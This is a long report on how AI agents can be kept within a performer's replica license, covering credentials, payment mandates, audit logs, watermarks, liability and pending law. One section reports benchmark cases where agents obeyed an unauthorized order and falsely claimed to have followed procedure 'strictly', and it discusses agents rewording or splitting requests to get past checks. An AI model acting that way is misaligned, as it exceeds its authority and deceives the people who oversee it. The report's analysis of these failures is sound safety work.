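An agent with delegated authority may do no more than its principal, the person or company it acts for. The snack company isn't allowed to use the actor's voice to sell dip, so its agent isn't either, even if the manager tells it to. The company can also give its agent less authority than it has itself, for example by limiting the agent to 20 recordings.

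This principle is easy to break when an advertising agency runs the agent, because the agency may have much broader access. AdCP lets a company authorize an agency for one brand or, with a single asterisk, for every brand it owns. Authorizing every brand at once is convenient for buying airtime, but an agent that took this as permission to use the actor's voice would use it for brands other than the potato chips the actor agreed to advertise.

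Purpose limitation, a term from data protection law, means that a permission covers only the purpose for which it was given. The license lets the company use the recording to advertise chips, but not dip. A check on authority alone could miss the dip advertisement, since the company lawfully holds the recording and is free to advertise its own dip. The purpose therefore has to stay attached to the recording, and the same limits should apply to anything the agent makes from it.

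### A credential for one campaign

A credential is a file that an agent presents to a tool as proof of what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outside services should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. For a replica, they also need to verify that the company giving the permission got it from the performer. A registry would give studios a single place to look up permissions, as Venable points out, but the lookup wouldn't show whom an agent works for.

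For the snack campaign, the actor's representative could sign a credential for the company, which could then sign a narrower one for its agent:

```
REPLICA      V-17
CHAIN        the actor > the snack company > campaign agent
MAY          generate up to 20 recordings
FOR          potato-chip advertisements, game-night campaign
WHERE        US and CA
UNTIL        midnight tonight, renewable while the license runs
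MAY PASS ON  only with the same limits or narrower ones
```

The chain and the limits state the delegated authority, and the "for" line states the purpose. The signature protects both from later edits. If a strike suspends the license, the agent can keep generating only until midnight because of the short expiry.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes several research systems that already do parts of this. One uses tokens that let an agent pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more. The campaign agent could give an editing agent access to one recording, and the editing agent couldn't widen that access. The survey notes, though, that a model may set the original scope, and the cryptography will enforce that scope even if it is wrong.

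Another system, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. This is close to what the dip case requires, but the dip request came a month later, perhaps in a new session, so the history would have to be kept with the recording. A third system, VERA, can revoke one link in a chain of permissions without removing access that a shared agent has through another valid link. An agency's agent could then lose the snack company's permission to use a voice and still use that voice for another client with its own license.

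A credential restricts an agent only in tools that check it. The generator can require a credential, but an ordinary audio editor will open any file without one. The airtime seller therefore needs to check again, using the purpose attached to the finished advertisement.

### Signed mandates from payment protocols

Payment companies face a similar problem when a customer lets an agent buy something later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed mandates, which are records of what the customer authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each starts in an open form that sets out the customer's constraints before the purchase is final. PayPal gives budget, product category and timing as examples. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), AP2 uses a cryptographic fingerprint to tie the mandates to the contents of the transaction. The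 parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

In the snack campaign, an open mandate would contain the limits for the whole campaign, and a final mandate would list a single recording, the product, the stations and the dates. The dip advertisement would need a new final mandate because its product and fingerprint differ, and the agent couldn't get one under an open mandate for chips.

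A merchant has a good reason to check a payment mandate, because it could lose the money in a dispute. A radio station earns the same from the airtime whether or not the actor consented, so somebody has to give it a reason to check. Reuse is also harder to limit for recordings than for payments. *Provable Authority* describes an addition to AP2 that lets an agent use each mandate only once. A generator could apply the same rule to making recordings, but anyone can play a finished recording again.

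### Talent rights in AdCP

AdCP comes closest to covering likenesses, since it includes "talent" among the types of rights that agents can license. AP2 and the general proposals for delegation weren't designed for likenesses. Under AdCP, a buyer's agent requests the rights, and the rights holder's agent grants them, rejects the request or marks it as pending. By AdCP's definition, a grant comes with credentials for generating content within the agreed scope, and with terms to embed in the advertisement's file. It can also include one address for submitting finished advertisements for approval and another for reporting their use. AdCP's *Build a Brand Rights Agent*, a guide for developers, adds a way to revoke rights during a campaign. The guide also has tests for requests that exceed the licensed scope and for expired campaigns.

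The embedded terms could have stopped the dip advertisement if the agent had copied them into the new file and the airtime seller had read them. But the product limit may be hard to apply automatically. AdCP's *Interface GetRightsSuccess*, which defines how a rights holder describes what is on offer, has separate fields for permitted uses and countries but none for products, and its content restrictions are plain text. The approval address is also optional, so a rights holder can grant the rights without reviewing an advertisement.

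These documents are specifications and example code, and there seems to be no public account of anyone using them for a performer's license. Performers, whom AdCP would protect, also have little formal say in it. The organization that governs the protocol has voting classes for brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers, but none for performers.

### How well agents follow written policies

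A company might skip the credentials and tell the agent to read the license and obey it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 65 office tasks in fictional companies. Each task came with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, along with files and simulated services such as email, chat and calendars. The rules differed for every task, so a model couldn't rely on a policy it remembered. Programs checked the results against 824 criteria, 28% of which concerned things the agent must not do. An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion for it.

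Claude Fable 5, at its highest reasoning setting, led the July 2026 leaderboard, passing 36.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.5%, and 28 of the 30 configurations scored below 25%. The top score a month earlier was 21.9%, so newer models have probably improved on these results.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. A typical task has about 13, so an agent that independently met each one 92% of the time would pass only about a third of its attempts. When the researchers allowed one failed criterion per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. For a licensed likeness, though, that one failure might be a breach of the license, such as the beer can.

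Some of the failures would be serious for a performer. In one test, the handbook let only two named people authorize a dismissal, and a vice president who was not one of them ordered the agent to dismiss someone. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt the researchers examined. In one, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead. A manager's message that "legal is fine with the dip ad" could likewise lead an agent to use a performer's likeness without the required authorization.

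In another task, a lab result had expired one day earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted it without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly." Nearly all the failed attempts ended with a similar assurance, so the actor shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of how it used the replica.

Adding a second model to check the agent helps but isn't enough. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that on an airline customer-service test, even leading agents often fail at least one of four attempts at a task. It proposes a checker that reads the whole conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes another model-based checker but warns that it offers no guarantee and shouldn't be the only control on high-stakes actions. Panavas and colleagues recommend turning firm rules into fixed checks on the agent's tools, which would work better for the snack license's terms on dates than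 for its terms on tone.

None of these tests involved a likeness license. The snack license would fit on a page or two, so an agent may well follow it more reliably than a 124-page handbook. But many of its terms call for judgment that a program can't easily grade. Panavas and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for clarification, although in several tasks the right response was to stop and notify someone. Ren's experiment did concern likenesses but tested decisions about single requests. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would give an agent a library of approved recordings, several tools and a second product to promote, then count how often the actor's voice ended up in the wrong advertisement.

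### When an agent should stop

An agent that asked permission at every step would save the company very little work. Agents can draft scripts and try out music without asking, because nobody outside the company hears the drafts. An agent should check the license again before it buys airtime and whenever the product, country, medium or dates change. If the license doesn't settle whether a use is allowed, the agent should ask the company or the actor, as the generator would. AdCP's pending response can include an expected wait, such as 48 hours, during which the agent can work on advertisements that don't use the actor's voice.

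A refusal should also change what the agent does next. In AdCP, the buyer can adjust a request if the rejection comes with suggestions, but a rejection without them is final. An agent that kept rewording a rejected script could eventually get it through. If a check misses 5% of forbidden scripts and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will get through.

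Some of AdCP's general advice would be risky for licensed likenesses. When a governance agent checks a purchase against the buyer's campaign plan and denies it, AdCP suggests that the buyer might split the purchase into smaller transactions. That may be reasonable for a budget, but an agent that split a request to use a likeness could turn one forbidden advertisement into two requests that each look harmless.

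If the manager reads the agent's objection and still orders it to use the game-night recording to advertise the dip, the agent should decline that step, name the license term it would break, and offer to ask the actor for consent or use a stock voice instead. It can carry on with the rest of the campaign.

The manager may know that the actor agreed by phone that morning, when the agent does not. If so, the actor's representative can update the consent record in a few minutes. The manager's word isn't a good substitute for that update, because the manager has no power to extend the license. The manager could still edit the advertisement by hand, but would be breaking the license knowingly, whereas the agent in October broke it by accident.

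It is less clear whether the agent should tell the actor about the order. A company would be reluctant to give its campaigns to an agent that might secretly report on it, and the agent could be wrong about what the license allows. The license could instead require the agent to log refused orders for the actor, as the generator logs refused scripts. The manager would then know about the rule before giving the order.

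## Verifying that the license was kept

In January 2027, after the license has expired, the snack company assures the actor that it followed the terms all year. The assurance combines three claims:

1. The generator made no forbidden output.
2. Nobody published a forbidden use of the voice.
3. The company reported and paid for every permitted use.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. When the agent put the actor's voice in the onion-dip advertisement, the generator had made only a permitted chip recording, so the first claim was true and the second false. If an employee gets a political script past the checks and then deletes the recording, the first claim is false and the second true. If an advertisement runs in Toronto within every limit but never appears in the company's reports, only the third claim is false.

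| Claim | Most useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden output | A complete usage log, and proof of which checks were running | The developer |
| No forbidden publication | Broadcast records and searches of platforms | Stations, platforms and monitoring companies |
| Every use reported and paid for | The company's reports, compared with the log and the broadcast records | All of them |

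One counterexample disproves either of the first two claims, but a search that finds none can't fully prove them. The third is closer to ordinary bookkeeping, and the union contracts cover it best.

### Reports and inspections

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, the company had to make commercially reasonable efforts to "develop and implement a method of tracking usage" of each voice replica, according to NAVA's summary, which also mentions an audit right. The union was apparently willing to sign before a working usage counter existed. This duty is weaker than a requirement to report usage counts, but a developer that never built a counter would have trouble showing that it had tried. The agreement also requires a project's credits to disclose that it used AI voice replicas, so performers at least know which projects to check.

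The Interactive Media Agreement for video games requires the employer to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Since pay for dialogue generated in advance depends on the number of lines, a performer who received three session fees for 900 lines could check the report by playing the game and counting the character's lines. A count of 2,000 would show that the report is wrong, but the report may still be wrong if the count is only 800, because the studio could have generated thousands more lines and cut them.

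The report is evidence for the third claim only. It covers characters and pay, not what the replica said, so it wouldn't reveal a slur. A character that generates its lines in real time may also speak most of them after the 90 days end.

The Commercials Contract requires the producer to let SAG-AFTRA inspect all relevant production reports, records and performers' contracts on demand when there is a dispute or an alleged one. The union can't browse a producer's files without at least alleging a dispute, but a suspicious radio spot would probably be enough to allege one. The inspection still relies on the producer's own records. If the voice developer is a separate company, the right doesn't clearly cover its usage log, so a performer should have the developer promise access too.

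The union must also submit a claim over unpaid use within six months of the end of the commercial's maximum period of use, or sooner if the producer released the performer from exclusivity before that. For the original yogurt commercial, whose period ends on September 2, 2027, the last possible date is March 2, 2028. Most other claims have a four-year limit, which starts when the performer knew or should have known about the problem. An unreported advertisement on a small station could easily go unnoticed for six months.

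The contract's rules for public service announcements create a record that a use was supposed to stop. The Ad Council, which produces many of these announcements, must copy the union on its notices telling stations that the permitted period is about to end. If a station runs one late anyway, the notices and a later takedown request are part of the evidence that leads the union to drop its claim against the council. Under the snack license, the company could likewise send every station an end date and copy the actor, so that in January it could show those notices instead of only giving an assurance.

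### The joint monitoring service

Inspection works only once somebody suspects a breach. To find unreported advertisements, SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers' Joint Policy Committee agreed in 2025 to recommend that an industry fund pay for an automated monitoring service. Outside companies would develop it, and both sides would oversee it. The committee promised to use its "good offices" to get producers to supply material and data, but that promise does not require producers to do so.

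There is no public sign that the service is running. When members approved the contract, SAG-AFTRA told them about an initiative to develop one. Notices from October and November 2026 on the Joint Policy Committee's *Bulletin* page concern pay rates, a survey, a town hall and a waiver. The service could exist without having been announced, but performers shouldn't assume that it does.

The two sides began researching ways to monitor television commercials in 2000. A trade-press report by Hiestand describes their plan to test invisible codes embedded in commercials, with money from the same fund. They aimed to track as many as five million commercials a week. A payroll company would follow the same sample through advertisers' media invoices, to see which method was cheaper and more accurate. One obstacle then was that commercials carried no trackable identifying information. The union now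 requires a code from AD-ID, a registry of advertisements, on commercials made under its contracts, according to AD-ID's *SAG-AFTRA Mandate One Sheeter*. The code identifies the commercial but not whose voice is in it, so someone has to link it to the consent record.

Payment companies are building some of these links for their own customers. XR, which handles performers' pay and delivers finished advertisements, says it tracks replicas from production until the advertisement runs, including where it may air and for how long. One of its executives expects audits in which somebody demands "all the pension payments made on behalf of that performer" across every version of an advertisement (StreamTV Insider's *As AI ‘performers’ enter ads, XR helps track rights, payment compliance*). Nobody could assemble those records by hand for an advertisement with 1,500 local versions for a carmaker's dealers.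 But XR works for advertisers and agencies, so a performer would still need a right to see the data. And if the agency had labeled a dip advertisement as a chip advertisement, it would appear compliant in XR's data.

Figures from someone with no stake in the answer are better. The union buys Nielsen's audience data to enforce a bonus in its film and television contract. Its chief negotiator said the data would let it "cross-check the data streamers give us" (TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA to License Nielsen Streaming Data*). The snack actor could do the same on a small scale. Suppose the developer's log lists 12 finished commercials, the company has paid for 10, and airplay records show that 11 ran. At least one ran without payment. The union's rate is $600.60 for each commercial a replica generates, whether or not it airs, so the company owes another $1,201.20 for the two it hasn't paid for.

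### Usage logs

That comparison depends on the developer's log, which the developer could edit after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable:

1. For each request, the generator writes its usual log entry and adds a cryptographic fingerprint of any finished recording.
2. It calculates a further fingerprint from this entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it.
3. Every hour, the developer sends the newest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the actor's union.

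Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, and therefore on the whole history. If the developer later removes a political script from entry 500, every fingerprint from that point on changes. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a result that doesn't match the union's copy. The union has to store only a short code each hour, and it learns nothing about anyone's scripts.

The chain doesn't stop the developer from leaving the political script out of the log. One remedy is to have the generator release each recording only after the log has assigned it an entry number, and to put that number in the file. If a recording then turns up on the radio with no matching entry, the log is incomplete. The chain also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true, but a company that declared Canada and ran the advertisement in London can't claim later that it told the developer about London.

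### Watermarks and content credentials

A recording on the radio can be matched to its log entry only if it still carries the number. A number stored in content credentials is often lost, since platforms tend to strip metadata. A watermark is part of the sound or picture itself, in a pattern that a detector can read but that is too faint for people to notice. If the actor records the dip advertisement off the air, a watermark could link it to the game-night request from September, which the agent declared as a chip advertisement. That would be strong evidence that somebody reused the recording for another product.

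A watermark's designer has to trade missed marks against false matches. Suppose the mark is a number of 32 binary digits, and that unmarked speech produces random digits when the detector reads it. If the detector requires all 32 to match, it will wrongly match a particular entry about once in 4.3 billion recordings. But music or compression may corrupt a few digits, so the detector probably needs some tolerance. If it accepts up to four wrong digits, the false-match rate rises to about 1 in 100,000. If it then compares each recording with 1,000 entries, about 1% of unmarked recordings will match one of them. A longer number fixes this but is harder to hide in a fifteen-second spot.

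How often a detector finds genuine marks depends heavily on what has happened to the recording, so its detection rate on clean files is a poor guide to its performance on speech under a jingle. Ordinary editing can weaken a mark, and a determined person can often remove one. People may also be able to copy a mark onto a recording the generator didn't make, perhaps to get the snack company into trouble. The developer should therefore compare the suspect recording with the one in the log before accusing anybody.

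A missing mark proves very little, because the recording could come from another company's generator or from a good impressionist. The developer also has to decide whether to make the detector public. A public detector lets the actor check any recording without asking permission, but it also lets people who try to remove the mark test whether they succeeded. If the developer keeps the detector private, the actor has to trust the developer's results.

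### YouTube's likeness detection

Platforms can search for the person instead of the mark, which also finds replicas that never had one. YouTube's likeness detection is the largest public example. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process. The person supplies a government photo ID and a short selfie video, and verification can take up to five days. YouTube turns the video into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and compares each new upload with it once. The person reviews possible matches in a queue and can request removal or archive the match, which leaves the video up. According to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), performers and their agencies can use the tool, and performers don't need their own channel.

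YouTube doesn't scan for a performer's likeness in videos that people uploaded before the performer enrolled. It also scans each upload only once, so a permitted advertisement that stays up after the license ends won't trigger a second alert. The performer would have to keep a list of the permitted videos and check them again on the day the license expires.

The tool also can't determine whether a use is licensed. It flags both a permitted chip advertisement and a forbidden dip advertisement with the same face. It can also flag real footage, and YouTube warns that people may see unaltered clips from their own videos in the queue. If an advertiser has ten thousand permitted versions, a forbidden one could be hard to find among them. Matching the entry numbers in the files against the log would automatically clear most of the permitted versions.

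The license's scope also matters when an uploader disputes a likeness claim. Since August 2026, such a claim has been able to block a YouTube video completely, and one ground for disputing it is "explicit consent," meaning documented, verified permission from the person (Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). If the snack company had licensed the actor's face, it could dispute a claim against the dip advertisement with a genuine signed license. A reviewer who checked only the signature would restore the video, so the reviewer would also need to check whether the license's list of products includes the dip.

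The snack actor, who licensed only a voice, benefits less from these measures. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September 2026, but as an extra layer to make its matches more accurate. Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* a separate tool that scans for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing, which YouTube began to introduce on December 4. Neither seems designed to find a spoken line about chips played over a picture of a bowl, and the search doesn't cover radio stations or podcast apps.

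YouTube doesn't appear to have published how often the tool misses a replica or flags the wrong person, and Rijo notes that it hasn't disclosed what share of disputes succeed. Even a very accurate matcher would make mistakes at this scale. Suppose a platform receives 20 million videos a day, and each has a one in a million chance of being wrongly matched to a given performer. The performer would get 20 false alerts a day. If someone misuses their face once a week, that is 140 false alerts for each real one. A stricter threshold that allowed one false match in 100 million would reduce the false alerts to between one and two a week, but it would miss more genuine replicas, especially where makeup, poor light or heavy editing has changed the face.

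A match can prove to the performer that a particular video exists, but an empty queue is only weak evidence that no such video exists.

### Hardware attestation

Everything so far concerns outputs. An actor may also want to know whether the checks in the license were running at all, since a developer could switch off the alcohol classifier for an impatient customer and switch it back on before the audit. Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement about what is running there. The procedure is roughly as follows:

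1. An auditor the actor trusts reviews the enforcement software and its settings, and records their fingerprint.
2. When the developer's server starts, the processor calculates the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded.
3. The auditor sends the server a new random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint together, with a key that belongs to that chip.
4. The auditor confirms with the manufacturer's certificate that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the two fingerprints.

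The random number stops the developer from replaying last month's answer. The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well as the program. Otherwise the developer could run the approved classifier with a looser threshold, which was Binker Cosen's worry about leaving the standard to the platform. When the settings are covered, loosening the threshold changes the fingerprint, and the auditor can detect the change without seeing any requests.

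Attestation doesn't prove that the software works. A classifier that misses 5% of forbidden scripts has the same fingerprint whether it catches a script or misses it. Attestation also covers only one machine, and the developer might have a second server with no checks. To rule that out, the parties could encrypt the replica and have an outside party release the key only to servers that pass attestation. This works only if the developer didn't keep an unencrypted copy from when it built the replica. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors, particularly with physical access to the machine. Here the developer has that access and is also the party under suspicion, so attestation is better evidence against carelessness than against determined fraud.

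### What 3,000 clean outputs prove

A log of a million entries is too long for anyone to read, so an auditor has to take a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 outputs at random and finds no breach. If the true breach rate were 0.1%, each output would have a 99.9% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 3,000 were clean would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When a sample contains no breaches, three divided by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

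That sounds reassuring until one converts it into outputs. A rate of 0.1% is 1,000 breaches in a million.

| Clean outputs sampled from 1,000,000 | Breaches that could remain, with 95% confidence | Hours of review at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 10,000 | 5 |
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | About 100 | 500 |
| 300,000 | About 8 | 5,000 |

The automatic check in the earlier example, which let through 500 forbidden requests out of a million, would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing the 3,000-output audit with no breach found. If the auditor finds one breach, the upper limit rises to about 1,600 in a million. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every breach. If reviewers miss half of them, perhaps because a testimonial sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know the actor, the limits double.

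An individual performer learns even less from an audit of the whole service. If the snack company made 10,000 of the million outputs, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 of them. Thirty clean outputs are consistent with a breach rate of nearly 10%, or more than 900 breaches of this license. But if the auditor drew all 3,000 from the snack company's 10,000, a clean result would be consistent with at most about eight breaches. The actor should ask for a sample from their own license, even if the developer's service as a whole is certified.

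The sample has to be random because breaches cluster. They may all come from one agency, or from the last week of December, when staff are in a hurry. A developer that chose the sample could avoid that agency or week without falsifying anything. To prevent this, the auditor can first get the log's latest fingerprint from the developer, then choose the entries using random numbers that neither side could have predicted. An auditor with a particular worry can also take a second sample from the risky entries, such as scripts that the software held and a person then released. The auditor needs to calculate the two results separately because the risky entries aren't typical.

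The log has to be complete because the auditor can't sample an entry that isn't there. If the developer made 10,000 political recordings without logging them, all 3,000 sampled outputs could be clean and the arithmetic correct, but the conclusion would be wrong by a factor of ten. The auditor can test completeness by checking published advertisements against the log. If the union collects 60 advertisements in the actor's voice from stations and websites and all 60 are in the log, the same approximation suggests that the log contains at least 95% of what was published. That holds only if the 60 are a random selection, and the easiest advertisements to find are probably the ones the company had no reason to hide.

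### Auditing private conversations

Advertising scripts are meant for the public, so auditing them exposes little beyond trade secrets. The snack company may not want an actor who could soon work for a rival to read its unreleased campaigns, but an independent auditor bound to secrecy can read them instead. Conversations are harder to audit because users might have a licensed celebrity voice read out a medical letter, or talk to it about a divorce. The performer has a fair interest in knowing what their voice said, but that conflicts with the user's fair interest in privacy. According to Disney, Epic keeps no transcripts of players' conversations with Darth Vader, which favors the players but leaves Jones's family with nothing to audit.

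A developer could store only a fingerprint of each reply. If a clip later appeared online, the family could check whether the replica had said it or somebody had faked it. The developer would need to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, or people could guess short replies and test their guesses. But fingerprints can't reveal a breach that nobody has reported, because no one can read the replies from them.

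Sampling offers a better compromise. The software could choose 0.3% of replies at random as it generates them, keep their text for the auditor, and delete the rest at once. From a million replies, that would leave about 3,000, enough for the calculation above. Attestation could show that the software chose at random and deleted the rest. Users should know about the sampling before they start talking, and the auditor should see each reply without the account name. If a user complains in June about something the voice said in April, though, the text will almost certainly be gone. That loss seems acceptable for a children's game, but not for a service that sells political advertising, since its messages were going to be public anyway.

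Searching for a likeness raises privacy problems because a platform has to scan everyone's face to find one person's. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that don't match an enrolled person. But Rijo reports that it keeps an enrolled person's template, legal name and verification video for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they turn the feature off. A performer who enrolled with a dozen platforms would have a dozen companies holding data that is especially valuable to a thief.

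### Copies outside the developer's control

Most of these methods assume that the replica runs on the developer's servers. If the snack company had its own copy, the developer's log would be empty, its attestation would cover the wrong machine, and the company could probably switch off any watermark that the software added after generating the speech. SAG-AFTRA's Commercials Contract requires producers to limit access to replicas and make commercially reasonable efforts to keep them secure. That reduces the number of copies but doesn't help anyone count them. A certificate of deletion has the same weakness, because the producer can sign one in good faith while a former employee still has the file on a laptop.

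If a licensee must have its own copy of the model, the developer can train a different watermark into each copy, so that the mark comes from the model itself and not from a later step that someone can skip. A recording made with a stolen copy would then show whose copy it was, if the mark survived. This would give each licensee a strong reason to protect its files. The watermark wouldn't help with a replica that a stranger built from a few seconds of a radio advertisement, because the developer had no part in making it. In that case, the actor can only use the outside searches, on whichever platforms offer them.

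## Who answers for a breach

Suppose that in November 2026 the snack company asks for the line "Go on, have another" for a short video of a bowl of chips. The script is within the license, and the company has correctly declared the product, countries and dates. But the developer's software update the week before disabled the tone check, and the replica's line sounds like a sneer at someone who has already eaten too much. Nobody at the company listens to the recording before posting the video on its social media page. A viewer reposts it as a joke, two million people watch the copy, and a health charity cancels a $20,000 job with the actor.

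The license required a cheerful tone, but the developer's system produced a sneer, which the platform showed to two million people. Although nobody was dishonest, the actor has lost $20,000. The actor could try to recover the money from the company that promised the cheerful tone, the developer, or the platform.

### The licensee, the developer or the platform

The company is the obvious first choice to hold responsible because it signed the license. A party that breaks a contract usually owes damages even if it was careful and honest. The company also chose to publish the video and could have listened to it first. One employee could play ten thousand fifteen-second advertisements in about 42 hours, roughly a working week.

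The company will object that it paid for a generator that checks tone and could not have known that an update had disabled the check. If licensees always bear such losses, developers have less reason to test their updates. Licensees also cannot listen to the output first when a replica talks to customers live.

The developer could have prevented the sneer more easily than anyone else, and repairing the tone check would protect every performer whose replica it hosts. But the developer has little control over a recording after delivery. If it had to pay whenever an editor added a beer cooler or a station in London ran the advertisement, it would probably hold every slightly unusual script, delaying honest licensees. It makes more sense for the developer to answer for the checks it agreed to run than for everything that happens to the recording. Even a working check misses some breaches, so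 the parties should agree beforehand who pays for those.

Most people saw the video through the viewer's repost. The viewer can delete that copy, but only the platform can find and remove everyone else's. A moderator couldn't tell from the video that it breaks a license, because the company has permission to use the voice and the limit on tone is in a private contract. A platform liable from the moment of upload would have to remove any replica whose license it hadn't read, including advertisements the actor wants people to see. The platform's responsibility should therefore begin when somebody tells it about the breach.

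The actor shouldn't have to investigate a software update before getting paid. The simplest arrangement is for the company to compensate the actor and then recover the money from the developer.

### How contracts pass on the cost

Contracts usually assign responsibility for a breach with an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Replica Studios, the developer provides an indemnity and is responsible for its licensees. A developer in that position has a good reason to choose its customers carefully.

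An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it goes bankrupt, as Lovo did. Software contracts often cap what a developer owes at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the snack company had paid $6,000 under such a contract, it would recover $6,000 of the actor's $20,000 and pay the other $14,000 itself. A licensee can ask for a higher cap or proof of insurance.

A studio may sell a replica to a buyer that has no contract with the union. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film and television agreement keeps the producer responsible for the performer's replica protections after such a sale unless the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility and the buyer commits in writing to follow the replica rules and arbitrate any violations. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably refuse. Without this clause, a studio could try to escape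 its obligations by selling a performer's replica to a company with no assets.

The security clauses in the film agreement and the Commercials Contract require only commercially reasonable efforts, so a producer with sound security may not have breached them if a skilled thief copies a replica. Limits on use are stricter. A producer that uses a replica for the wrong product can't defend itself by showing that it tried not to.

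### Arbitration, damages and injunctions

Union contracts usually send disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears both sides and gives a binding ruling. This tends to be quicker than a lawsuit, and the union can bring the case for an actor who couldn't afford a lawyer. But an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so it doesn't extend to a viewer who never signed anything, and probably not to a developer whose only contract is with the snack company.

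Damages for breach of contract aim to put the actor where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. For an unpaid commercial, that means paying the missing fee. The harm from the sneer is harder to value in money. The company will argue that the actor has already received the full fee, and that nobody could have foreseen the canceled charity job when the license was signed. US courts generally award such knock-on losses only if they were foreseeable at that time. The parties can avoid this argument by fixing a sum in the license, such as $5,000 for each advertisement that breaks a tone or content limit. Courts usually enforce such a term if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty.

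Under the film agreement, if a producer breaks its commitments on synthetic performers, the union can seek damages that aren't necessarily limited to what a human would have earned, as the Association of Talent Agents explains. A similar term for misused replicas would help, because a producer that risks only the fee it should have paid anyway has little to lose by not asking for consent.

While a video is spreading, an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) is often more useful than money. A court could order the snack company to take down its video, and the order would also bind anyone acting with the company who knew about the order. It generally wouldn't bind a stranger who reposted the video independently. To reach the viewer, the actor needs a right that doesn't depend on a contract. State rights of publicity qualify, but they mostly cover commercial use and may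 not cover the viewer's joke.

### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create such a right nationally. It would let every person, famous or not, decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the original text with its own version and approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026.

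One of the committee's changes appears to extend the text to licensed replicas used outside their license. The original text required knowledge that the material was a digital replica "that was not authorized," so a licensee could have answered that the actor had authorized the replica, whatever it was made to say. The new text refers to a replica "the use of which was not authorized."

It may not cover every broken term, though. In copyright law, US courts distinguish between exceeding the scope of a license, which infringes the copyright, and breaking a promise in it, which is only a breach of contract. The bill doesn't specify whether the same distinction applies to replicas. An actor who wants the stronger remedy should therefore write "the company may use the replica only in a cheerful tone" instead of "the company will keep the tone cheerful."

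The bill also limits what people can sign away. They couldn't assign the right during their lifetime, and a bankruptcy court couldn't transfer it to their creditors. A living adult's license could last at most ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Having a lawyer wouldn't make a vague license valid, as it can under California's AB 2602. The adult would have to sign personally, because the committee removed an option for a representative to sign. A child's license could last at most five years, would end when the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. None of these limits would apply to licenses under a union contract that deals with digital replicas.

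After a person dies, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorized public use of the likeness. An old film that is still on sale would count, so the estates of most well-known actors could renew easily.

Under the bill, a licensee could keep using finished work after the license ends, "in a manner consistent with the terms of that license." If the snack license gave an end date for generating speech but none for publishing it, the company could argue that its December advertisements may run indefinitely. But the bill covers conduct under a license only if the parties sign that license after the bill becomes law, so it would not govern the actor's license from January 2026.

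### Generators and platforms under the bill

Under the proposed law, a company or individual would become liable by making a replica available to the public while knowing, or willfully avoiding knowing, that the use is unauthorized. Generating a forbidden recording wouldn't by itself break the law. Anyone except an online service would avoid liability by removing the material as soon as feasible after learning that the use is unauthorized.

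A developer would be liable for its tool only if the tool met one of three tests:

1. Its primary purpose is to produce replicas of specifically identified people without authorization.
2. It has little commercially significant use apart from that.
3. The developer, or someone working with it, markets the tool for that purpose.

A generator built to run licensed replicas would normally fail all three tests, even if its checks were poor. This protects general-purpose tools, but it means the developer with the disabled tone check would face no claim under the bill for supplying the generator. A service that sold a voice it had licensed only for research, as Lovo allegedly did, might meet the first test, but if it used an invented name for the voice, it could argue that it hadn't identified anybody. Talking characters are harder to classify because the developer's own system may deliver each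 line directly to the public.

Platforms would have to remove material as soon as feasible after a valid notice. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the removed material's digital fingerprint. They would have no general duty to look for replicas. The rule about later uploads suits a fake that nobody may use, but a fingerprint identifies only the file, not whether a particular use of it is permitted. If the snack company posted a permitted advertisement and a rival then used the same file to mock the actor, a notice about the rival's post could lead the platform to block the company's next upload of the advertisement.

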